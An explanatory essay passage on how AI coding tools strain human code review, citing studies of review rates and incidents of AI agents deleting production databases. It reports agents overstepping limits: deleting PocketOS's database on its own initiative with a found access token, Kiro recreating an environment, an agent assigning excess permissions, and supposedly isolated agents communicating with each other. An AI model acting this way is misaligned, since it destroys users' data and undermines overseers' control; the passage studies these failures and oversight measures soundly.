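Programmers also review each other's finished code. A *pull request* is a proposed set of changes to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before the author merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this review at a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

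By April 2026, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. By these figures, the number of pull requests with no human review grew roughly ninefold.

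Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. These figures suggest that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention and gave less of it to most of the extra work, although an approval without comment can follow a careful reading.

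The obvious signs of poor quality did not increase. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. The lost reviews may have been catching few serious faults, or automated review may have caught those faults instead.

However, these measures could miss a real decline in quality. He et al. point out that the merge rate is less informative once review becomes more lenient, and that the other measures don't capture defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. The company had no comparable group that kept full human review, so the study can't separate the effect of less review from the effects of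 other changes. He et al. conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

AI-written pull requests received less review but still took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a merge, after allowing for the author, month and size of the change.

Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The contributors who seem to automate the most, whom the study calls fleet operators, had review rates below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before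 agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI received no explicit review before they were closed.

### Two deletions

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, decided on its own initiative to delete the data and carried out the deletion itself. A single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, deleted both the data and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

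Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk. The agent used Railway's API, which deleted data immediately, whereas the website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway later recovered the database.

The agent was both producer and executor, and it needed no one's approval. Railway responded by giving the API the same 48-hour delay. A person or program that notices the mistake during that time can reverse the deletion and prevent the loss, though the change doesn't add an approver. The delay would also help if an inattentive person had approved the deletion.

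The cause of another deletion is disputed. In December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for Amazon's cloud customers went down for about 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times, as relayed by Reuters, reported that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and calls the disruption extremely limited. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records both accounts.

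The two accounts differ on who was to blame, but not on the agent's authority. An agent acting with an engineer's permissions can do whatever those permissions allow. The Decoder reports that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes normally require it. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access. This again requires a second person, but it will prevent a similar outage only if that person reads the change.

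Requiring more parties also helps less if they influence one another. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with one another, so agents with separate identities may not make independent judgements.

### What incident records leave out

People write incident reports when something has gone wrong, so a collection of them can't show how often separation worked. A prevented deletion may leave little trace. danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, asked for help after Railway's own agent appeared to have erased a database. According to an automated reply, the deletion had the status "Discarded" and nobody had ever applied it. If that is correct, the agent had only proposed the deletion, and the case became public because the user thought the data was gone.

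Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode's approval classifier blocked during the company's own use. In one case, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The classifier can therefore stop serious mistakes, but Anthropic chose these examples, and they don't show how many similar actions the classifier allowed.

Counting refusals doesn't show whether the refused actions were dangerous; someone would have to examine them to know. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and treats this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But if each session had 26 actions, a classifier that blocked 0.4% of harmless actions would refuse at least one action in about 10% of sessions, even if no agent attempted anything harmful.

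An incident report also cannot show what would have happened under a different arrangement, so it does not measure the effect of adding an approval step. If PocketOS had required a person to approve the deletion, that person might have stopped it, or might have approved it, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. If Amazon had required peer review in December, the reviewer might have missed the fault.

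METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Better logs would make causes easier to establish, but estimating an approver's miss rate also requires checking a random sample of the actions it allowed. If one approved action in 10,000 were harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none, so developers will still need tests with planted harmful actions. To compare human and automatic approval in real work, they could randomly assign sessions to one or the other and have someone grade the results without knowing which was used.
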